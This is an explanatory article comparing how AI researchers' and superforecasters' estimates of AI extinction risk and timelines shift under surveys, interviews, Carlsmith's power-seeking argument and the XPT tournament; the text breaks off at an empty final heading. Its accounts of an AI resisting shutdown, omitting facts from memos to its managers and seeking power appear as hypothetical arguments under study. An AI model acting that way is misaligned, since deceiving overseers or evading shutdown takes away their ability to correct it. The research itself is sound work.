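# How AI experts' risk and timeline estimates change under deliberation and argument

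## What separates a one-shot answer from a deliberated estimate?

Researchers regularly ask artificial intelligence (AI) specialists to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a disaster on that scale, and the year by which machines will be able to do whatever people can do. Most of the published figures are one-shot answers, which a person gives once, in a questionnaire, without discussion, feedback or scoring. Far fewer people have given a deliberated estimate, which follows some mix of reading, discussion, rival arguments, incentives and a chance to revise. Nobody can yet check either kind of estimate against the outcome, so how an estimate changes under argument is one of the few things researchers can test.

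### Fifteen minutes in a large survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey drew 2,778 respondents, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) described it as the largest survey of AI researchers to that date. According to the peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one journal, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and got answers from 15% of the working addresses. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk. The team offered each respondent $50, or a charity donation of the same amount, because a pilot had shown that payment increased the number of replies.

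According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the survey takes about 15 minutes. Each respondent estimates when AI will be able to do four narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, giving three probability-year pairs for each, and then answers a random selection of broader questions. The survey ends with a question about human extinction, on which few respondents can have spent more than a minute or two.

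In the main version of the question, respondents give the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median was 10% among another 661 people, who got a version about humans' inability to control advanced AI, and 5% among 655 who got a version limited to the next 100 years. AI Impacts acknowledges that it cannot tell how much of this probability respondents assigned to extinction and how much to disempowerment.

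*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main risk question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

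Much of the median's doubling from 5% to 10% in fourteen months is probably an artefact of round numbers. People tend to answer 5% or 10% and seldom 7%, so a shift of a few respondents in every hundred can double the median. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the main version gave at least 10%; in 2024, 51% did across all three versions. The same effect appears within a single round, since 51% of those who saw the 2023 version about loss of control gave at least 10%, and its median was 10%. AI Impacts also drew a fresh sample of recent authors for each round, so the two medians cannot show whether anyone revised an estimate.

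### What other settings add

The simplest thing deliberation adds is time. Someone with several weeks can look up how often comparable disasters have happened, or notice that this week's estimate contradicts the one they gave last week. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022.

A study can also add arguments and almost nothing else. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) had AI experts rate their agreement with nine statements about advanced AI, read one brief, randomly selected passage, and rate the statements again. The experts did this in a single questionnaire, with no debate.

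In a discussion, an opponent can challenge the particular reason a participant has just given, while an essay can address only the objections its author foresaw. But discussion also creates social pressure. People may move towards the group's estimate out of politeness, or refuse to change their own because somebody was rude. The Delphi method is meant to remove this pressure while still letting participants learn from each other's reasons. Participants give anonymous estimates in rounds, and between rounds the organisers show them the group's answers and reasons. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a recent case in which a panel of 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025.

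Incentives also differ. AI Impacts pays respondents the same $50 whatever they write, while a scored forecaster's reward depends on the number they give. Under one common rule, the penalty is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who said 40% for something that never occurred loses 0.16, and one who said 5% loses 0.0025. This works for next year's events but not for extinction, because the question stays open for decades and nobody would be left to pay if it happened. Organisers sometimes use reciprocal scoring instead, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. That gives people a reason to take care, though part of the care goes into guessing other people's answers.

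Deliberation also gives people a second chance to answer, without which researchers couldn't measure how their estimates change. But a person who has already put 5% on record may feel some need to defend it.

These studies also recruit different people. Superforecasters are generalists with top accuracy records on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. The organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of a risk area, and these experts may or may not be machine learning researchers. Neither background fully prepares someone to forecast extinction. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that closed soon enough to score, and Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI with no special training in forecasting.

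Comparing the Delphi panel's median with the AI Impacts survey's median mixes the effect of deliberation with the effect of who was asked, because the two groups of experts differ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 269 of the 272 people on the Delphi panel had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine listed a frontier AI company as their employer. Among the conference authors who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2023, 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

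### Three measures of change

Studies usually report the shift in a group's median first. This can hide a lot of change in individual estimates, because the median may stay the same if half the group raises its estimates and half lowers them.

Discussion can narrow the spread of a group's answers without moving the median. Statisticians often measure spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking. For the main AI Impacts question in 2023, that distance was 19 percentage points, nearly four times the median.

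Two groups converge when the gap between their estimates shrinks, such as the gap between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. Whether they have converged can depend on how the gap is measured. Suppose two forecasters say 20% and 0.2% before a discussion, and 12% and 0.1% afterwards. The gap between them has shrunk from 19.8 to 11.9 percentage points, but the higher estimate has gone from 100 times the lower one to 120 times.

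| | Higher forecast | Lower forecast | Gap in percentage points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 0.2% | 19.8 | 100 | 4.83 |
| After | 12% | 0.1% | 11.9 | 120 | 4.91 |

The gap between the two forecasts shrank by 40% in percentage points. However, the ratio of the larger forecast to the smaller one grew, and the gap in log-odds also grew slightly.

The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and the table uses natural logarithms. An even chance has log-odds of zero, and less likely events have negative log-odds. The scale suits arguments because evidence multiplies odds, which shifts log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting probability. Suppose two people, one at 0.1% and the other at 10%, hear the same new argument, and both judge it twice as likely to be available in a world where AI proves catastrophic as in one where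 it does not. By Bayes' rule, both should double their odds, which moves the first to about 0.2% and the second to about 18%. The gap between them in log-odds is unchanged, though in percentage points it has nearly doubled.

If everyone in a study becomes somewhat less worried, the gap in percentage points shrinks even when no one has come to agree with anyone else. Log-odds are therefore a better guide to who persuaded whom. Percentage points still matter to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the difference between 20% and 12% affects that decision far more than the difference between 0.2% and 0.1%.

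### Offhand, considered or entrenched

A researcher's answer of 5% in 2023 could be offhand, considered or entrenched. If it was offhand, the researcher had never settled on a figure and produced a plausible small one on the spot, so reflection should move it a lot, in an unpredictable direction. If it was considered, the researcher had already weighed the main arguments on each side, so hearing them again should change nothing. If it was entrenched, the researcher would keep it whatever anybody said.

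The surveys themselves provide some evidence that experts answer offhand. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which human-level AI would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The two wordings should produce the same forecast, but the combined answers put an even chance 17 years away under one and 34 under the other. Risk estimates can also depend on how the question is asked, at least among people outside the field. Karger and colleagues, who ran the XPT, found that college graduates gave probabilities of extinction from AI that were lower by a factor of nearly a million after they saw examples of rare events (such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning) and answered in the form "1 in X".

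AI Impacts doubts that this carries over to researchers. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001% and who wanted a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would type 5. Many respondents also gave far more than 5%, and those answers would need explaining too. This is a fair reply to the claim that 5% is just a clumsy way of writing "almost nothing", but it does not show that anyone who answered 5% had thought it through.

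An estimate that survives months of argument may be considered or entrenched, so stability alone cannot distinguish the two. It might help to check whether participants can state the opposing case in terms its supporters would accept. A better test is for participants to name in advance an observation that would change their minds, then to see whether it occurs and how they respond. A considered estimate should not change when old arguments are repeated, but it should change in response to news it had not already taken into account.

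An offhand estimate can stay the same if the challenge to it is weak. A brief passage may not be enough to dislodge a number that the reader made up ten minutes earlier and still remembers. A stable group median is also weaker evidence than it seems. On its main question, AI Impacts got a median of 5% from 149 people in 2022 and again from 1,321 people in 2023. All of them could have been guessing, because a large group of guessers from the same field will tend to produce the same median twice. Only repeated answers from the same individuals can rule that out.

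### Where these studies are weak

The most common flaw in these studies is the lack of a control group. When a group's median drops from the first answer to the last, the cause may be the arguments, the act of answering twice, or events in the world. A comparison group that answers twice without seeing the arguments would help to separate these causes. In Field, some participants formed such a group by reading a magazine article about AI that never mentioned human-level AI or existential risk. A control group adds little expense to a short questionnaire, but the organisers of a study lasting months would have to recruit and pay people who take no part in the debate.

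News that arrives during a study causes a related problem. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task, measured in hours of expert work, an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, while the survey was still running, METR, which publishes the measurements, added a new Anthropic model to its chart. People who answered after that date could see a result that earlier respondents could not. A control group corrects for this only if its members answer on the same days as the other participants.

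Participants also select themselves. AI Impacts left risk out of its invitations for this reason. Even so, Portfolio notes that the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from frontier AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. A deliberative study has to disclose its topic, because people will not sign up for weeks of argument about extinction without knowing the subject. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an extreme case of selection. It is a Czech report on filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI laboratories, one of whom put the chance of extinction at about half and another at no less than ten percent. The interviewers approached people through their own contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and members of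 safety teams were over-represented, as the interviewers admit.

Dropout biases the results when the people who leave differ from those who stay. AI Impacts calculated a worst case for its 2023 survey, in which 95% of those who started also finished. If the missing 5% were the least worried respondents, the true median would be at about the 47th percentile of those who finished, where the answer is still 5%. Only 73% finished in 2022, so the same calculation puts the true median near the 32nd percentile of finishers, where the answer could easily be lower. In a study of argument, the people who leave may also be those who found the other side's case tiresome, which would make the remaining participants look more open to persuasion than the group that started.

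## Do researchers answer differently after more thought or after hearing the arguments?

Most AI researchers have never taken part in an organised debate about AI risk, but some have read about the subject on their own, answered the same question twice, heard the arguments from an interviewer, or reviewed a long report. Their answers give some idea of how thought and argument affect estimates when there is little or no group pressure.

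### Researchers who know the safety literature

If thinking about AI risk makes people more worried, the researchers who know the subject best should be the most worried. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most people on the list had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest were mainly doctoral students, along with about 20 LinkedIn contacts and some safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. Academics made up 66% of the sample, industry staff 16% and safety researchers 9%. These percentages fit 86 answers better than 111, and with 86 answers, only eight would be from safety researchers.

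Field asked respondents how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the tendency of AI systems to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but this looks like a mistake, because in the body of the paper 37% knew at least a little about it and the other 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

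Respondents who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Some links were weaker. For example, familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in those answers.

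Field suggests that some sceptics may not know the research, rather than disagree with it. But worry could just as easily lead researchers to learn about it. A researcher who finds an AI catastrophe plausible has a reason to read about it, while one who finds the idea silly will probably read little. The sample adds to this problem, because the safety researchers had chosen their field before they saw the survey. Only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so eight safety researchers could account for much of the gap between 15% and 41%.

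Knowing a term is also a poor measure of how much someone has thought about the idea. In the same survey, 43% had never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or knew only the name, yet many of them must regularly do what it describes, which is fitting a model by reducing its average error on training data. A researcher can likewise understand instrumental convergence without knowing the term, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems.

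Field finds two worldviews among the respondents. Some see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and want to build it later or never.

The evidence for these two world views is that researchers' answers correlate, but they would correlate in the same way if researchers were spread evenly from relaxed to worried. Many respondents also held a mixture of the two views. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

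The safety researchers differed from the others far more about whether people can control AI systems than about whether those systems will develop self-preservation drives. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that such drives will emerge was 3.71, compared with 3.35 for academics and 3.36 for people in industry. Their average agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI was 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. The second gap is about four times the first, though averages from about eight people are rough.

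### The same researchers three years later

Researchers who return to a question after a few years have at least had time to think about it. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) recontacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. They received 84 replies in 2019 and could match 49 to the same person's earlier forecast. Both times, these 49 people answered, in the same form, a question about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

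Between 2016 and 2019, the group's date for a 50% chance of this moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57. The change was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Among researchers first contacted in 2019, the date was 2060, close to the whole 2016 sample's 2058.

Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of stability. That seems fair for the field as a whole, but a 14-year shift among 49 people is weak evidence that individuals kept their views. The team calculated the group's date by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and taking the median of each of the curve's two parameters across people. This gives a sensible group forecast but doesn't show how many people changed their answers or by how much.

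For narrower tasks, the new respondents expected 13 of 18 milestones sooner than the 2016 sample had. They expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller 24.7 years sooner, and to do well in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, 29.3 years sooner. Their dates were earlier even though the 2019 question set a higher bar, asking when someone would achieve the milestone publicly rather than when it would become feasible.

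Researchers who based their date for human-level AI on their expectations about particular tasks should have moved that date earlier too. But the date hardly changed, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between respondents' milestone forecasts and their dates for human-level AI. This suggests that many researchers estimate the more distant date without considering their forecasts for particular tasks, as one would expect if they were answering offhand.

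The survey provides less evidence about risk. The median respondent gave a 2% probability that human-level AI would have an "extremely bad" effect on humanity, with extinction as the example. Zhang and colleagues pooled the old and new respondents for this question, so we can't tell from the comparison with 2016 whether any individual had become more worried. The team also presented no arguments during the three years between the surveys, so respondents had only their own reading and the news to go on.

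### Ninety-seven interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, put the arguments to 97 machine learning researchers in February and early March 2022. All but five came from lists of people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. In the invitation, Gates asked about the benefits and risks of AI but did not mention AI safety. Very few of the people invited replied, and Gates thinks those who did were friendlier than most.

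Each conversation began with the future of AI in general, including whether and when machines might be able to replace people in all current jobs. Gates then asked the researcher to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Engineers don't know how to turn human values and intentions into a formula that a machine can optimise. A very capable system may therefore pursue something slightly different from what its designers meant, which could be dangerous.

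The next argument was that such a system would try to protect its plans. If the AI executive notices that its plans fail whenever somebody shuts it down, it would have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a built-in wish to survive, because avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. If its plans need human approval, it might also leave inconvenient facts out of the memo it sends to its managers.

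At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers accepted the argument about shutdown. The same number accepted the argument about mistaken goals, but 58 rejected it at some point. Only 95 gave any answer, so at least 18 must have both accepted and rejected it within a single conversation. The count is imprecise, since one person labelled most of the transcripts and nobody systematically checked the labels. Even so, many of the researchers seem to have been working out their views as they spoke.

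Many of those who objected thought that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or would test systems and add safeguards before releasing them. The most common replies to the shutdown argument were that nobody would design the system's objective that way and that people or other AI systems would supervise it. Others pointed out that humans also have badly aligned goals, and 17 researchers said they worried more about people misusing AI.

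Some researchers changed their minds during the interview. Of 30 people who said at some point that AI of this kind would never arrive, nine also gave a date, though four of the nine put it more than 200 years away. Gates asked 58 people directly whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. The share is probably lower for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated with the interview or unlikely to have changed their minds.

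Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. The follow-up questions, which Gates quotes in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, allowed only yes or no answers. When asked "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?", 42 people (51%) said yes. Twelve (15%) said that the interview had led them to take some new action in their work.

The 42 reports of a lasting effect are hard to interpret. The researchers did not say whether they had become more or less worried, and nobody asked them for a probability before or after the interview. Of those who had accepted the argument about mistaken goals, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Some people who had told Gates during the interview that they hadn't changed their minds later reported a lasting effect too. A researcher could truthfully answer yes just because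 they had learned that the field of AI alignment existed, and only 41% had heard of it before.

There was also no comparison group, and respondents were answering the person who had interviewed them, so some may have said yes out of politeness. Their interview answers did not predict whether they later acted. None of the thirteen researchers who had expressed interest in working on alignment reported taking a new action. The twelve who did report one had either said they would not work on alignment or given no clear answer, sometimes because Gates never asked.

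In the same post, Gates reports that researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments. Gates also reports hints that the interview may have had more lasting effects on people who were new to the subject. If so, that would support the idea that many first answers are offhand, because people who have never considered an argument have the most to learn from it.

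### A short passage assigned at random

Field also compared respondents' views before and after the randomly assigned reading. One passage, by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, summarised the fear that advanced AI will pursue the wrong goals. Another came from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. The control was the magazine article.

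Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase could have been due to chance. The passages had similar effects, though participants found Russell's the most convincing. Field takes the lack of a clear change as a sign that experts hold coherent world views and may become defensive when challenged.

A simpler explanation is that the test was too small. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage if they divided evenly. If individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of 0.7 points on the five-point scale, two groups of 22 would have to differ by about 0.6 points for the test to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is more than half the distance from "neutral" to "agree", and few passages that take less than five minutes to read would be likely to make that much difference to ratings.

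The scale could also miss real changes. Someone whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 3% to 6% might still tick "disagree" both times. Because Field measured agreement with statements, the result can't be converted into a change in probability.

Some readers' comments seem more like considered disagreement than defensiveness. One complained that the passage extended a trend without addressing whether it would level off, citing Moore's law, which would eventually require impossibly small transistors. Another saw dramatic storytelling but no evidence. These readers had understood the argument and rejected a particular step. Their objections would not necessarily apply to a longer argument that supported that step.

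### A full argument, premise by premise

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022, first published in April 2021) gives a much longer argument about AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%.

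His employer, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked a range of people to review a draft, and twelve of the public reviews give probabilities. Their median is just under 3%, close to Carlsmith's figure, but the estimates vary widely. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, gave at least 77%.

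The reviewers disagreed about different premises. Thorstad thought there was only a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that looked attractive. David Wallace, another philosopher, thought there was just a 10% chance that anyone would be able to build the AI systems in question by 2070, but he thought large failures were 95% likely if the first three premises held. Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the most dramatic of Field's passages, estimated 0.5%. He expected the technology to take longer and thought it would be relatively easy to correct systems that went wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who estimated 65%, saw many ways the world might never get a useful warning, and Soares expected governments and companies to respond badly even if they got one.

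Nobody recorded what the reviewers believed before they read the report, so we can't tell from their estimates whether it persuaded them. Their estimates differed by a factor of millions, even though they had all read the same argument carefully. Several reviewers had well-known views on the subject, and Open Philanthropy did not choose them at random, so the range of their estimates is weak evidence of what AI researchers as a whole believe.

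The company Good Judgment then put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, who first worked alone in September 2022. Afterwards they could question each other on a shared platform, other superforecasters added estimates, and everyone could revise their answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the final medians with Carlsmith's own estimates.

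| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
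| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| The six figures multiplied | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

In 2023, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought it more likely that people would build the AI systems he describes and that safe ones would be hard to make. Their combined probability for the three premises was twice Carlsmith's. They were less pessimistic about what would happen next, especially about whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow until humanity permanently lost control, which they gave a 5% chance and Carlsmith gave 40%.

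Field's survey found a similar disagreement: safety researchers and other experts held similar views about AI systems' drives but differed about the off switch. Many of Gates's interviewees also expected testing and supervision to be enough. In all three cases, many of the less worried people accepted much of the argument that AI systems could go wrong, but trusted people to stop them.

In the table, the superforecasters became less worried after discussion by one measure and more worried by another. The product of their six medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. Neither change is a clean measure of persuasion, because the product of the medians may not be anyone's actual view, the final round included extra people, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds.

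Soares and Kokotajlo also worried about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a forecaster splits an event into many steps and ends up with a probability that is too low. People hesitate to give any single step 95% or more, so the product shrinks with each step they add. They may also forget to estimate each step as if all the earlier ones had happened. If AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, for example, governments have probably been coping badly, which should raise the probability of the next step.

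Soares would reverse the argument and list everything that has to go right for humanity to survive. A forecaster who was equally cautious about each of those steps would get a high probability of catastrophe. Good Judgment therefore asked the superforecasters whether the product of their probabilities for the steps to catastrophe differed from the estimate they would have given directly. In 2023, the median direct estimate was about five times the median product.

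The superforecasters' estimate was higher again when they were asked a different question. They gave a 6% chance that, if human-level AI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. They gave a 40% chance that it will arrive by 2070, so the combined probability is 2.4%. That is consistent with the 1% in the table because it allows an extra 130 years for the catastrophe.

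The superforecasters who knew more about AI were not more worried than the others. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts, and their median overall estimate when working alone was 0.15%, slightly below the median for the eleven non-experts. The experts' estimates varied widely, though, and three of the ten gave 5% or more.

In May 2022, a year after publishing the report, Carlsmith wrote that his own estimate had risen above 10%. He says the superforecasters' much lower figures, which came later, changed his view "somewhat" but not heavily, and he gives no new number. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and he doubted how much a record on short-range questions should count for a question about 2070. He also already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was, so he learned little from finding more of them.

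These reasons could come from careful thought, or they could be excuses for a view Carlsmith is unwilling to change. In his favour, he concedes that since higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in his fears, their lower numbers should make him at least a little less confident.

Carlsmith considers the gap on the last premise, where he gave 95% and the superforecasters 40%, less important because he sees that premise as largely a question of ethics. Multiplying the probabilities of the other premises gives 5.4% for him and 0.5% for the superforecasters, still about a factor of ten apart. He suspects that much of the remaining disagreement comes from how much weight people give to considerations they all know about, and he notes that these weights are harder to argue about than the considerations themselves.

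## What happened when experts and superforecasters debated for four months?

In the XPT, FRI put superforecasters and specialists on the same teams and offered them money to persuade one another, whereas the superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's premises argued mostly with each other. The tournament had 169 participants and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The participants

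FRI's full report on the tournament counts 80 experts among the 169, which leaves 89 superforecasters. Hadshar's post on the AI results, written with FRI, reverses the two figures. This must be a mistake, because the same post reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

Only 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI. Another 15 studied long-term risks to humanity in general, 12 worked on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and nine on the climate. FRI's "domain expert" medians for AI questions include only the AI specialists, so they come from about 30 people.

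FRI recruited experts by writing to university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising openly. The call for applicants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked anyone interested to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. Hundreds of people replied, and FRI chose those with the strongest publications and work experience. According to the full report, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a leading threat to humanity.

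Some people also stayed away because of their views. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the organisers, says that three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong and that forecasting such risks would be no fun. He also thinks some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours forecasting them. If so, the tournament lost people from both extremes, and including them would have widened the gap between the two groups.

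Some participants doubted that the AI experts knew enough. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried more about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. But FRI divided the 169 participants into teams, so he met only a small fraction of them. A participant from the less worried camp complained that most of the people who feared AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

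The AI experts were about as worried as other AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that year gave 5% on a broader question with no deadline. But the tournament can't show whether people with deeper technical knowledge would have been more persuasive.

### Four rounds of forecasts

In the first stage of the tournament, participants worked alone, recording their forecasts and reasons before they saw anyone else's answers.

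Even so, these answers were less offhand than survey answers. FRI's background notes for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates, including four of 5% and one of 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord. A participant who put the risk of extinction at 22% suspected that many people had treated Ord's figure as the highest reasonable answer. Another recalled that about an eighth of their group had used Carlsmith's approach with their own numbers. If the first answers already drew on the published debate, there was less for the later stages to change.

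FRI then put superforecasters and experts into separate teams. The expert teams mixed people from all the fields, so an AI specialist might discuss AI with people who studied nuclear war or the climate. Everyone could revise their forecasts.

In the third stage, FRI merged these teams, and superforecasters and experts began to respond directly to each other's arguments. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and participants could revise their own forecasts once more.

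This order helps show who persuaded whom. People with a similar background probably prompted any change in the second stage, while the other camp could have prompted a change in the third. But FRI had no control group that skipped the discussion, so something other than the arguments may also have contributed to these changes.

Everyone had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. FRI also gave each person a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, and some people answered all of them. McCluskey counted 59 questions. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would rather have argued about a few central points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

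Participants wrote more than five million words, but across 169 people and 59 questions that averages only about 500 words per person on each question. FRI had no comparison group with fewer questions, so it can't use the tournament to test McCluskey's objection. FRI later ran a separate project on AI alone.

### Rewards for accuracy, argument and guessing what others think

In *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers told applicants that they would compete on how accurate their forecasts were and how persuasive their reasons were. FRI could judge forecasts of near-term events by waiting to see what happened. To reward persuasion, it asked teammates to vote on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and paid the winners cash prizes.

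For forecasts beyond 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimate and predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions came closest got the highest scores.

Suppose the experts' median on some question is 3% and the superforecasters' is 0.4%. One participant, who believes the risk is 20%, predicts medians of 4% and 0.5%. Another, who believes it is 1%, predicts 10% and 5%. If the penalty is the squared error in percentage points, the first participant's penalty is 1² + 0.1², or 1.01, and the second's is 7² + 4.6², or about 70. The first participant does much better because their predictions were closer to the actual medians, and the participants' own beliefs about the risk don't affect the score.

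The method rewards participants for learning the other camp's arguments but gives them no reason to change their own estimates. A participant who estimates 20% can learn exactly why superforecasters estimate 0.4%, collect the reward and stay at 20%.

### The final forecasts on AI

Participants could revise their forecasts until October 31, 2022. Hadshar gives the final medians. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

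| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

After four months of discussion, the AI experts still thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The ratio was much larger for earlier dates, at 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030.

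The two groups disagreed less about how likely a catastrophe was to end in extinction. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives 25% for the AI experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These ratios are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the groups mostly disagreed about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people at all.

The two groups expected broadly similar progress in what AI can do but disagreed sharply about its consequences. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI experts put the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2100 at 25%, while the superforecasters put it at 2% or 3%. He thinks the less worried participants expected society to adopt AI gradually and under regulation.

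The teams' written summaries include the argument about shutdown that Gates had put to researchers. Worried participants also argued that people would hand over critical systems because AI ran them more efficiently, and that an attack might need to succeed only once. The others replied that people would consider it too risky to give AI that much control and would defend themselves if it turned on them. They also doubted AI would have much reason to hunt down the millions of people in remote places.

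Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of extinction risk than the rest. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. Hadshar suggests that these lower estimates deserve more weight if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events.

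One reason for caution is that the top fifth of AI experts was just five people. The superforecasters also scored better only because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, whom many of them knew from earlier forecasting work. The two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, and since most participants gave low estimates, those with low estimates could score well just by making that assumption.

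The short-range questions don't resolve the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

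### How little the estimates moved

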